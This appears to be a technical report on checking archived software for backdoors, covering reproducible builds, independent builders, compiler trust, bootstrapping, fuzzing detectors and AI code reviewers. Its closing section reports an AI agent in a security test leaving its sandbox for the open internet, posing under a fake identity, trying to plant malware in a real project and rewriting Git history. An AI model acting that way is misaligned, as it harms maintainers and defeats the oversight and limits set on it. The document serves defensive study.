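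An operator who may need to rebuild packages after an attack should store the build records, old dependencies and rebuilding tools with the archived packages, because metasnap and snapshot.debian.org are online services that may be unavailable or compromised by then. Rebuilding with debrebuild also fails if the original machine used any package that was never in the main part of Debian's development version.

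### Two different tests

People call a package "reproducible" if it passes either of two tests, but only the second checks the original build machine. In the first, a test system compiles the package twice, varying conditions such as the date and the folder path, and compares the results. This is a good way to find causes of variation, but both files come from the test system, so the test would not detect a backdoor that Debian's own build machine had put in the version users download.

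In the second test, the tester rebuilds the program under the original conditions and compares the result with the file that Debian distributed. The service reproduce.debian.net has done this since late 2024. Some people call this the easy test because it keeps the conditions the same. Gevers, of Debian's release team, replies that it is the test that matters to users, because they want to know about the programs they run.

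Reproducible Builds found that 36,427 packages (96.9%) in trixie, the Debian release of August 2025, passed the first test on ordinary PC processors. Levsen reported in May 2026 that 95.6% of trixie's packages for those processors passed the second test. The second test's pass rate was 91.7% for packages that run on any type of processor and only 82.7% for trixie's security updates on PC processors. The updates an operator installs to keep an old release safe may therefore be harder to check than the release itself.

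Debian now uses the second test to decide what it will release. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since then, Debian's software has blocked new packages from the next release, forky, if they fail to match. It also blocks new versions that fail to match if the package used to match. Packages that have never matched can stay for now. In May, these came from 512 source packages on PC processors, where 97.2% of forky's packages matched. The release team also grants exceptions, such as one for the ARM version of the bpftune package (Debian, 2026).

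The decision will help people who restore forky in the 2030s, but not people who want software from before capable AI. reproduce.debian.net covers only trixie and later releases, so the operator would have to rebuild a 2020 snapshot themselves.

A program that matches its original when rebuilt soon after release may not match when rebuilt later. Cascadian (2023) recompiled the packages that Debian's machines had built on 16 September 2023, days after the original builds, and reported the results in *Verification Builds and Snapshots For Debian*. Of 538 builds, 461 matched, 28 differed and 46 failed. Cascadian worried that some had matched only because both builds took place in the same month or year, and suggested repeating the test with the clock set 398 days ahead.

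The text-search program grep shows another way this can happen. In May 2026, someone noticed that a rebuilding service for Arch Linux listed grep as matching, although their own rebuild did not match. Part of the build fetches translations from the internet, and these can change. An operator should therefore repeat an old test rather than rely on its published result.

### How often old software matches

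The best evidence on old software comes from Nix, a package manager whose build recipes specify every dependency exactly. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) used 29 snapshots of the Nix package collection dated between 2015 and 2024. They recompiled every package whose original compiled file was still on the project's server, about 1.3 million builds in all, and compared each new file with the original. The share that matched rose from 35% for packages from 2015 to 93% for those from 2024.

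In 28 of the 29 states, more than 99% of the builds succeeded. The exception was the July 2015 state, where a third of the builds failed because an old version of make, the program that runs the compilation steps, crashed in the newer build environment.

The rise was uneven. In June 2020, the share of matching Python packages fell from 96% to 6% because an update to Python's installer had changed how it compiled code. The share was back at 96% by October. Today, someone who checked a snapshot from that June would find about 3,000 extra mismatches, all with the same innocent cause. In the smallest Nix installation image, more than 95% of packages matched from May 2019 onwards, a much higher share than in the whole collection, which is encouraging for an operator who only needs a basic system.

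Malka and colleagues tried to find the causes of the mismatches automatically. Dates explained the mismatches in 13% of the packages they could analyse, and their four checks together explained 19%. An operator with a large old snapshot is therefore likely to find many differences that no simple rule explains.

The high success rate for compiling also depends on Malka and colleagues having downloaded each package's dependencies in compiled form instead of compiling those too. An operator who distrusts the original build machines may want to compile everything, and then a package that fails to compile blocks every package that depends on it. In 18 of the 29 states, such failures would have blocked an average of about 36% of the packages. One failed build of dejagnu, a testing tool, would have blocked 51,405 packages.

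Many of these failures are easy to get around. The dejagnu build succeeded when retried, as did the builds whose failures had blocked more than half of the blocked packages. Of 179 lasting failures examined by hand, 44 came from tests that depend on the date, such as one using a security certificate that expired in 2021. For these, the operator can set the computer's clock back or skip the tests.

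The study relied on a server that has never deleted its old files, but the Nix community is discussing whether to remove some. Without the original compiled files, researchers would have nothing to compare their rebuilds with.

Results are much worse where programmers compile packages on their own machines and upload them, because usually nobody keeps a complete build record. Dietrich and White used two automatic tools on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages. One tool rebuilt 68.0% of them and the other 56.5%, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of those rebuilds, respectively, were identical to the published files. The first tool's most common problem was failing to find the source code repository.

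*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) tested packages from the main collections for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds passed, depending on the collection. The standard was looser, since it ignored differences in stored dates, file order and some descriptive files that the computer never runs. The biggest obstacle was identifying exactly which version of the source code the programmer had compiled.

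Rebuilding a program from the wrong source code can cause a false alarm. Google and Oracle both recompile popular Java packages from Maven Central, the main public collection. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examined 85 releases whose rebuilds used different source code from the originals. Such differences were rare, affecting 268 of 265,690 pairs of compiled files. Usually, a tool had generated part of the source code differently in each build. For the text library commons-text, the repository's label for version 1.11.0 pointed to a change that the published program lacked. Anyone who trusted the label would have compiled the wrong code and might have suspected an attack.

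### The rebuilds of 30 March 2024

The day after the xz-utils backdoor became public, nobody knew whether it had altered programs on Debian's build machines. Philipp Kern asked whether rebuilding some recent security updates could answer that question. Cascadian (2024) reported the first results within hours in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*.

Eleven updates for Debian's stable release matched bit for bit when rebuilt, including the file server samba, the web proxy squid and the font editor fontforge. The xz-utils package that Debian had just rolled back also matched, after some trial and error to find the right snapshot. A twelfth update, openvswitch, was still compiling. Cascadian had not yet tried Chromium, Firefox or Thunderbird, which take a lot of time and disk space to build.

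Cascadian cautioned that the rebuilding machine might have run the backdoored xz-utils itself, because it had used packages from Debian's development version in the previous two months. Compiling xz-utils also requires an existing copy of xz-utils, which may have been the backdoored 5.6.0. If the backdoor had altered programs in the same way on both machines, the files would still have matched.

The sample was also small. If an implant had altered 1% of packages at random, eleven rebuilds would have had only a 10% chance of including an altered package (1 − 0.99¹¹). A 95% chance would have required about 300 rebuilds. A real attacker would choose targets deliberately, and web browsers are an obvious one.

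Later that day, Salvatore Bonaccorso asked for a pre-release check of an update to util-linux, a set of basic system programs. Bonaccorso (2024) acknowledges in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* that the first upload lacked the source code. Cascadian wanted a signed copy to be sure of testing the same update.

### What a match proves

If a rebuild matches the archived program, either both machines left the program unaltered or both altered it in the same way. A clean machine would have compiled SolarWinds' Orion without the SUNBURST backdoor, so comparing the two builds would have exposed the implant on SolarWinds' build machine, provided that Orion's build was otherwise reproducible. But the implant acted only when the machine was compiling Orion. Matches for other programs from that machine would not have revealed it, so the operator has to rebuild every program that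 matters.

A rebuild also copies any backdoor in the source code. Anyone who recompiled Debian's xz-utils 5.6.0 under the original conditions would have reproduced its backdoor, because the malicious script was in the release package that Debian compiled. If the original compiler secretly inserts a backdoor, a rebuild with that compiler will insert it again, so it helps to have several builders and different compilers.

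Within those limits, a match can make a later cutoff acceptable. In the invented example of the file-transfer program, the programmers finished version 4.1 before the attacker arrived, but the build machine compiled it afterwards. A clean rebuild would expose the backdoor and give the operator a clean copy. The operator could then apply the cutoff to the dates of the source code and build tools, and ignore the compilation date.

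### Programs that do not match

For open-source software, it is often simplest to use the new file. An operator who has compiled a program from trusted source code on a clean machine no longer needs the archived version, whether or not the two match. A mismatch still needs investigating if the archived version is already running somewhere or was used to compile other programs.

For recent Debian systems, van Baal-Ilić recommends debian-repro-status, which checks the installed packages against the published results. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had no match, few enough for people to work through. One source package often produces several compiled packages, and the operator may need only those that match.

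Software can also check whether a difference matters. Dietrich and White wrote a tool that uses fixed rules to ignore harmless differences in Python packages. It accepted 60.2% of the rebuilds from one rebuilding tool and 78.9% from the other, counting only rebuilds from equivalent source code. Such rules need care, because a difference that looks harmless may not be. Dietrich found that two builds of one Java package performed the same checks in a different order, which could change what the program does.

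Closed-source programs are harder to check because only the supplier can recompile them. The operator can ask the supplier to do so on a newly installed machine, preferably with an outside auditor watching. Kettle, a system that Reproducible Builds describes, could let the operator rely less on the supplier's word. It compiles the program in a sealed part of the processor, which signs a record of the source version, the tools and the resulting file. The source code can stay secret, but the operator has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Kettle can't verify a program compiled years ago, so the supplier would have to use it to recompile the old source code.

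If the supplier has closed down or refuses, the operator can replace the program, run it on an isolated machine, or choose a copy from before the attacker first gained access to the supplier.

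## How many independent builders are enough

Even when a rebuild matches the archived program, an attacker may have altered both build machines in the same way. Additional independent builders make this less likely, but after the first two or three, the differences between builders matter far more than their number.

### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of subverting any one builder, and success with one doesn't help with the others. The chance of subverting all *k* builders is then *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.05 and three builders, that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

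In practice builders share things, such as a compiler or a hosting company. Let *c* be the chance that the attacker subverts something shared and so controls every builder at once. (This *c* is a probability, unlike the loss *c* in the cutoff calculation.) The chance of subverting them all becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ᵏ.

| Builders | Nothing shared | *c* = 0.001 | *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
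| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 286 | 1 in 80 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 889 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the shared risk is 0.01, a third builder barely helps, and even a thousand builders could not bring the total risk below 1 in 100. Two builders with a shared risk of 0.001 are much safer. These values of *p* and *c* are invented, but the pattern is the same for any others. Once *p*ᵏ is well below *c*, only reducing *c* lowers the total risk much.

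Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

### How many builders have to agree

*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) announces a tool that lets users choose which builders they trust and how many of them must have reproduced a package before Debian installs it. According to the documentation for *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the user is trusting that the chosen builders will not collude in large enough numbers to defeat the threshold.

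A long list of builders can be less safe than a short one if the user requires few confirmations. Suppose an attacker has already altered Debian's own build machine and has an independent 5% chance of subverting each of five other builders. If the user requires confirmation from two of the five, the attacker succeeds 1 time in 44, because subverting any two is enough. If there are only two other builders and both must confirm, the attacker succeeds 1 time in 400. Requiring three of five lowers the chance to 1 in 863.

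Requiring every builder to agree is awkward for daily updates. If each honest builder has a 10% chance of failing to match a clean package for an innocent reason, requiring all five to agree would block 41% of clean packages. Requiring only three of the five to agree would block less than 1%. But someone restoring an archive only has to do it once and can investigate each mismatch, so a sensible rule is to use two or three very different builders and require all of them to agree.

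When builders disagree, no central authority decides who is right. The documentation for rebuilderd, the program most of these builders run, says that no single builder has the definitive answer and that users can ask several or run their own. Gevers wrote in May 2026 that, for Debian's next release, a package's maintainer can ask the release team for an exception but has to explain why the mismatch is hard to fix.

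An operator restoring old software has to settle disagreements without such a team, and should set the program aside until somebody has found out which bytes differ and why. Taking a majority vote would be a mistake. If four builders rent machines from the same cloud company and the fifth uses a computer at home, the fifth may be the only honest one.

### What builders have in common

| Shared by the builders | What an attacker could do with it | How to vary it |
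|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Add the same backdoor to every build | Check the compiler with an unrelated one |
| Base image, the ready-made system each build starts from | Replace a build tool for everyone | Assemble the system from separately obtained copies |
| Processor and firmware | Change code while the machine compiles it | Use machines of different makers and ages |
| Cloud host | Alter every rented machine | Run at least one builder on privately owned hardware |
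| Administrators | Use one stolen password everywhere | Choose organisations with no staff or accounts in common |
| Network | Send everyone the same altered source | Download at different times and places, and compare with old hashes |

Some projects already vary several of these. Reproducible Builds reported in June 2026 that DevGuard, a security project, compiles its software on both GitHub and a German government platform and compares the hashes. *Debian Taco* compares builds from pairs of similar Linux distributions, such as Trisquel 11 and Ubuntu 22.04, and uses different types of processor. In one test, release files made on Trisquel with an ordinary PC processor matched those made on Ubuntu with an ARM processor.

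Those files contained source code. Compiled programs for the two processors could not have matched, because the processors use different instructions. Trisquel is also based on Ubuntu, so both could easily contain the same malicious package. When the programmer used a newer version of each distribution, the two new results again matched each other but not the older pair. If builders differ too much, their results stop matching even when nobody has interfered.

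Builders normally have to use the same version of the compiler to get identical files, which limits how independent they can be. The compiler is one of the best places to hide a backdoor.

### The builders that exist today

In May 2026, Levsen counted about five builders running rebuilderd for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. The Debian Wiki's list of builders includes Levsen's own and those of two companies, Visar Systems and Evolix. Levsen asked for more volunteers so that people would not have to put all their trust in him.

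The Debian builders would probably expose tampering on one of Debian's build machines. They would be much less likely to expose a backdoor in Debian's compiler package, because rebuilderd recreates the original build environment, including that compiler. The builders also all depend on rebuilderd. kpcyrd wrote both rebuilderd and repro-threshold, so an attacker who took over kpcyrd's accounts might be able to falsify both the results and the check that uses them.

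Contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, compile each release on their own computers and publish signed hashes. They all use the same build tools, including the compiler. StageX, a distribution of compilers and other build tools, requires different maintainers to reproduce its software before release.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that lets many people report what they built from the Nix package collection. Each person's computer signs a record of the build recipe and the hash of the result. A trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. One central server stores them, and an intruder there could not forge the signatures but could withhold a report whose hash differs from the others.

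In October 2025, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi found very few independent builders and knew of no package manager or app store that used the builders' results (*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*). That has started to change. Besides repro-threshold, the Android app store Neo Store can now restrict itself to reproducible apps. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, has added an independent builder, so some of its apps can have more than one confirmation.

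These efforts mostly cover current software, and older software is harder to rebuild. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid collection had once reproduced exactly. According to Reproducible Builds, 83% still compiled, and 94% of those still matched, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An archive should save the builders' signed results along with each program, because a new builder may be unable to repeat the work ten years later.

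### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could keep adding a backdoor even after every trace of it had gone from the source code. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger ten years earlier. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so programmers use the old version of the compiler to make the new one. The attack takes advantage of this:

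1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the login program, the first piece adds a secret password to it. When the compiler recognises its own source, the second adds both pieces again.
2. The attacker compiles this source, which produces a malicious compiler.
3. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

Anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source with the malicious compiler gets another malicious compiler. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the backdoor. A hundred builders who use this compiler will all produce the same backdoored login program, with the same hash.

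Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never noticed. In a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler writes that Thompson also altered the program people would have used to inspect the compiled code, so that it hid the change.

An operator who has only one compiler cannot rule out such an attack by adding builders, although many programmers doubt that it could last in practice. In LWN's *Comments on "Pulling Linux up by its bootstraps"* (2024), one reader pointed out that no program can recognise every possible compiler from its source, so a big enough rewrite would remove the attack. Another replied that the malicious code doesn't have to recognise compilers. It could insert itself into any compiled program it handles, because such files have a standard layout. Wheeler notes that an attacker could also include many separate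 triggers, so that some keep working when the source changes. The attack is still difficult, and the xz-utils attacker did not need it.

### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, tests whether a compiler matches its published source. The operator needs a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same hidden code, as well as the source of both the archived compiler and the compiler that originally produced it.

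1. Repeat the original build of *A* with the parent and check that the result is identical to *A*. A malicious compiler can pass this test, but a failure shows that the operator has some setting wrong.
2. Compile the parent's source with *T*. Call the result *B*.
3. Compile the source of *A* with *B*. Call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

The file *B* will differ from the parent because *T* chooses different processor instructions. But *B* and an honest parent come from the same source, so they should behave the same way. Likewise, two honest compilers can turn a program that calculates 2 + 2 into different files that both print 4. Since *B* and the parent are themselves compilers, behaving the same way means producing the same output file from the source of *A*.

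If *A* contains hidden code that is missing from its source, the comparison will fail because *C* will lack that code, unless *T* or the machine running the test adds the same code. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Even if *A* and *C* match, somebody still has to read the source, because a backdoor written openly there will be in both files.

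Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler called tcc. The files did not match at first, because a known bug made tcc choose needlessly long instructions and because tcc never set two unused bytes to a fixed value. Once he had worked around both problems, the files were identical. He also tested a deliberately malicious Lisp compiler. This time the files differed, as they should, and the differing part contained a reference to the login program, which no uncompromised compiler would treat specially.

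Wheeler's largest test was on GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, with Intel's compiler as *T*. A colleague first tried to check Fedora's copy of GCC, but Fedora had not kept enough information about how it was built. Wheeler then built GCC 3.0.4 himself and checked that. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler gave errors on three newer ones. It took him a long time to discover that GCC's build process reused one library when it should have recompiled it. After he corrected this, all the files matched.

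### Why an old compiler makes a good check

Wheeler recommends using a compiler *T* that is much older than compiler *A* and unrelated to it. Somebody who tampered with *T* would have needed to recognise a program that did not exist yet, which he calls improbable unless the attacker also controls the source of *A*. In that case, they could write *A* to set off a trigger already hidden in *T*.

A newer *T* is a weaker check, because whoever made it could have added triggers for many older compilers. An earlier version of *A* is also a weaker check, because both versions may have inherited the same hidden code.

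All this depends on the old compiler really being old. An operator could use a compiler from a factory-pressed disc made in 2005 to check one from 2020 or even 2026.

Getting such an old compiler to process the newer source is difficult. GCC 4.8, released in 2013, was the first version that needed a C++ compiler as well as a C compiler. The operator may have to compile several intermediate versions first. Somebody must read the source of each one, because an attacker could add self-copying code to one version and delete it from the next. Comparing only the first and last versions of the source would miss this, which Wheeler calls a pop-up attack.

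### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach, called bootstrapping, avoids relying on any existing compiler. Programmers begin with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Distributions usually begin with a set of precompiled programs instead. For Guix, a Linux distribution that tries to build everything from source, these once came to about 250 megabytes, which is next to impossible to audit, according to its manual.

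On ordinary PC processors, Guix now begins with a 357-byte program called hex0. Janneke explains in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. hex0's own source is a list of such digits with comments, so a patient reader can check every byte against the processor's manual.

It is also easy to check hex0 without trusting it. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* shows that two standard Linux commands do the same job and describes a replacement written in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. When given the source of hex0, the Brainfuck program produced output identical to the original file.

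Guix starts from hex0 and builds a series of slightly better tools, then a very simple C compiler. This compiler builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and Mes compiles tcc. With tcc, Guix can compile GCC 2.95.3 and, after more steps, GCC 4.9.4. From there, Guix builds more than 22,000 packages.

Guix's method still needs a running Linux kernel and a ready-made 25-megabyte program that directs the first steps. *live-bootstrap*, a related project, doesn't need an existing Linux kernel. It starts with a tiny substitute called builder-hex0, then uses a small kernel called Fiwix, and compiles Linux later.

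Bootstrapping removes the need to trust a large compiled program, but the operator still has to trust millions of lines of source code. A backdoor in the source of tcc or GCC 2.95.3 could affect everything built afterwards. The bootstrap route is also getting harder to maintain. Janneke points out that building the main C library has required Python since 2018, and Python needs a C compiler.

People can bootstrap on several systems and compare the results. One LWN reader recalled that, in 2019, programmers built the Mes C compiler on three Linux distributions and got the same hash each time. Another reader proposed repeating the whole bootstrap on PCs of very different ages, with AMD and Intel processors, unrelated firmware, and different brands of disk drive and video card. This second reader also worried that everyone follows one fixed sequence of old GCC versions, and would prefer several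 routes to the same result.

One of live-bootstrap's programmers agreed that varied PC hardware would be a useful test. Older computers are especially useful, as older compilers are, because the maker of a 2008 computer would have had to prepare it to attack software that nobody had written yet. This argument holds only if nobody has updated the computer's firmware since.

### What remains trusted

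Every PC runs other software before hex0. *Finding the Bottom Turtle* describes hundreds of megabytes of firmware that prepare a modern PC for use. Some of this firmware keeps running afterwards and can change a program without the operating system detecting the change. Intel and AMD processors also contain a small separate computer with full access to the machine, and the machine's owner cannot inspect most of the software it runs.

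Replacing the firmware helps only partly. Coreboot, an open-source replacement, still needs closed components from Intel or AMD on recent PCs. According to an LWN reader in 2024, avoiding them meant using hardware about ten years old. *Finding the Bottom Turtle* suggests starting with a very simple machine whose first program is physically wired in, then using that machine to build firmware for a better one. Nobody has yet built a modern system this way.

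To survive the comparison, a firmware attack would have to work on machines from different makers and alter their output identically. That risk is much smaller than the risk of one malicious compiler shared by every builder, though nobody can put a number on it. Some LWN readers, however, thought firmware was already the weaker point and so saw little practical benefit in bootstrapping.

Chips are harder still to check. Wheeler considered applying his method to them, but no two untampered chips are exactly alike, so tiny manufacturing defects would set off false alarms. Comparing the circuits might also take an electron microscope. One partial answer is a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it. An LWN reader built a slow but working computer on such a chip. It can run Fedora and the tools that design its own circuits, and the factory could not easily have known where on the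 chip to place a backdoor.

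## Searching old source code for backdoors already there

Independent builders can show that an archived program matches its source code, but not that the source is harmless, so somebody also has to examine the source. Even a basic operating system has far too much code for people to read closely, but a few mechanical checks can show where to look first.

### Checks that need little reading

One check is to compare each release package with the project's repository. For xz-utils, this comparison would have listed Jia Tan's script, along with a great deal of harmless material. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen compared a later, clean version of xz-utils with its repository. The release package had dozens of generated files that were not in the repository, and four of them totaled nearly 64,000 lines.

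Kekäläinen concluded that a careful packager could not have found the xz-utils backdoor with reasonable effort. Jia Tan had hidden the script in build-to-host.m4, a standard file. Files of this kind are so convoluted that malicious code in them looks much like ordinary code. The change that added the disguised test files contained no test to go with them, but only another xz-utils developer would have found that odd. The one clue Kekäläinen saw was the serial number in the malicious file's header, which was 30, while copies in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5a. He thought looking for such clues would take an insane amount of work.

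A computer could do most of the checking that would otherwise be done by hand. The altered file originally came from gnulib, a public collection of code that many projects copy. A comparison published by Openwall (2024) found only a few changes between gnulib's original and the malicious copy, starting with the serial number. An operator with an archive of a whole distribution could compare every copied standard file with its original and read only the differences. This would not help with files that a project wrote for itself.

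Regenerating the release package from the repository is better still, because nobody has to read the generated files if the result matches. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Simon Josefsson describes scripts that do this for five projects, including Libidn2 and GNU SASL. He had prepared all five releases himself with this check in mind. He also tried xz-utils 5.8.1 but gave up because he could not recreate the combination of build tools used to make it. The operator should expect the same difficulty with most old releases.

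Binary files need a separate list because a reviewer cannot see what a change to one does. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rated 66 important Debian packages by how well they would suit an attacker like Jia Tan. About 35% had suspect binary files among their tests, and 3% had them among the program code. The overall score combines how much other software depends on the package (30%), how the project reviews changes and promotes contributors (30%), binary files (20%) and automated build settings (20%). A language model makes some of the judgements.

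This score can help an operator decide which packages to examine first, but it does not detect backdoors. Yan and colleagues checked it against only one attack, the one on xz-utils, which had inspired parts of the score. The ranking hardly changed when they switched language models, but that does not show that the ranking is correct.

The operator can also list every change by a contributor later shown to be malicious, as Collin did for Jia Tan. This requires the project's history, which some archives lack, and it misses changes by attackers who haven't been exposed.

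### Running programs to provoke a backdoor

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor does not crash the program. ROSA, the tool for which Kokkonis and colleagues collected 17 backdoors, monitors system calls instead. These are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

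The ROSA paper uses the example of sudo, which runs a command with another user's rights if the password is correct. All wrong passwords should lead to the same system calls, the ones that print an error message. If a backdoor makes the wrong password "let_me_in" run the command, the system calls will be different. ROSA has no information about passwords, so it first spends a minute collecting a range of ordinary inputs. It then fuzzes the program for hours and matches each new input with the ordinary one that takes the most similar path through the code. If the two produce different types of system call, ROSA raises an alert.

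ROSA found the backdoor in 87% of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven alerts per run, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that searches compiled programs for suspicious text, found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Thirteen of these runs tested a program from a Belkin router. For that program, all ten runs that started from the standard examples failed, but only three of the ten that started from simple web requests did. It therefore helps to know where outsiders' data enters a program.

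A newer tool, Lily, compares two versions of a program. It raises an alarm only if an input makes the new version behave unlike its own normal runs and the old version does not behave that way on the same input. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested it on 13 open-source programs in ten-minute runs:

| What Lily examined | Runs that caught a planted backdoor | False alarms in runs on clean code |
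|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Complete releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The release figures vary greatly between programs. Lily detected the backdoor in every run for seven of the 13 programs, but in only 31 of 80 runs for the image library libpng. Two updates of the sound library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms. Both triggered a false alarm in every run, so repeating the test would not have cleared those updates.

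Lily can only check code that the fuzzer runs. In a sample of 337 code changes, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because the test programs that feed inputs to the projects' code were immature at the time. With the projects' current test programs, it usually reached nearly all the changed lines. An operator examining old code should therefore use the newest test programs and run them on a separate machine.

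Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour by contributors instead of examining the code. Kokkonis and colleagues report that a machine-learning model by Ganz and colleagues found 15 of 19 attacks this way, with a false alarm rate of about 11%.

### AI models as code reviewers

AI models can read code that a fuzzer never reaches. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 working attacks in ten open-source projects and had six AI review systems examine the changes. The best, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 79% of the attacks, whether each came as one change or was split into several. The rate fell to 69% when each piece was bundled with genuine work and a description that plausibly explained both. *PRWeaver* gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless changes the systems would also have reported.

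The amount of code under review at one time mattered much more. Three systems using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 found 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed each change separately, with 24 harmless changes mixed in. When they reviewed all the changes together, they found only 16% to 22%. If the full list of differences between two versions is too long for a person to read, Kekäläinen suggests giving it to a language model. These results suggest splitting the list into the original changes first.

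Some reviewers saw the malicious code but misjudged it. One attack made two changes to a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen login cookie would keep working after the owner changed their password. The AI reviewer described both changes correctly but mistook them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience.

Compiled programs are harder to review than source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, gave AI agents compiled network programs and standard tools for analysing them. A skilled person could have spotted the backdoors relatively easily, but the best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. The models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the instruction that ran an attacker's commands, but assumed it was a normal feature and never checked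 where the commands came from.

Quesma's later results table, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that false alarms are avoidable. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with a false alarm rate of 17%. Neither PRWeaver nor this table includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

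### How much a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean result should lower the operator's suspicion. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the code contains a backdoor. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The numerator is the chance that the code has a backdoor and the detector misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the code is clean and the detector raises no alarm.

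Suppose *p* is 10% and the operator uses Lily on a complete release. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, and the second term of the denominator is 0.9 × 0.957 = 0.861. The chance of a backdoor falls to 0.017/0.878, or 1.9%.

The 83% detection rate may be too optimistic for old code. If the fuzzer reaches only 32% of the code and a backdoor is equally likely to be anywhere in the code, the rate drops to about 27%.

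| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, as tested | 83% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 68% |
| Lily, reaching a third of the code | 27% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on a compiled program | 49% | 17% | 6.4% | 24% |

With either of the weaker detectors, a clean result hardly changes the starting figure of 10%.

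False alarms become a bigger problem when the operator checks a whole system. At a rate of 4.3%, a clean system of 2,000 packages would produce about 86 alarms. If one package contained a backdoor, each alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. Each alarm from Lily comes with the input that caused it and a few lines of code, so people could work through 86 alarms. An AI reviewer's alarms may take longer to check, because the model can describe code that does not exist, as Gemini 3 Pro did in one of Grabowski and colleagues' tests.

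### Backdoors unlike the known ones

Tests measure detection rates on backdoors that somebody already knew how to find or make. Ten of the 13 backdoors in Lily's test were artificial, and the other three came from real attacks that people had discovered within days. A backdoor that has survived for years in an archive has escaped the usual checks, so it is probably harder to find than those in the tests.

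ROSA's test set leaves out the xz-utils backdoor because that backdoor responds only to a message signed with the attacker's private key, and a fuzzer would have to break the encryption to produce one.

ROSA and Lily can detect a backdoor only if it makes unusual system calls. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that any meaningful backdoor must use system calls, because a program cannot affect anything outside itself without them, but those calls may be ones the program normally makes. A program whose backdoor only weakens its encryption, like one of the ScreenOS backdoors, can send and receive data exactly as it did before. Both tools would also miss a deliberate memory error until someone exploited it, although ordinary bug-finding tools might catch it.

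AI reviewers can look beyond system calls, but their training may limit them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that language models work best on material similar to what they learned from, such as widely used open-source code. A hospital's old in-house program may be quite different. In PRWeaver, Claude Code also wrote the attacks, so the results may not apply to attacks devised by people or other models.

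Attackers can also revise a backdoor until a public detector no longer flags it. Operators are safer assuming a detection rate well below the published one and combining methods that fail for different reasons.

### When the suspected attacker is an AI system

According to Red Sky Alliance, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 went onto the open internet during a security test and targeted a real project that no person had chosen. The project was unrelated to the test, but its name shared a keyword with the test's fictional scenario. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get the project to accept a hidden malware installer along with a working bug fix. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent used a fake identity and rewrote the Git history when challenged. Approvals recorded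 in a project's history are therefore weak evidence that independent people reviewed a change.

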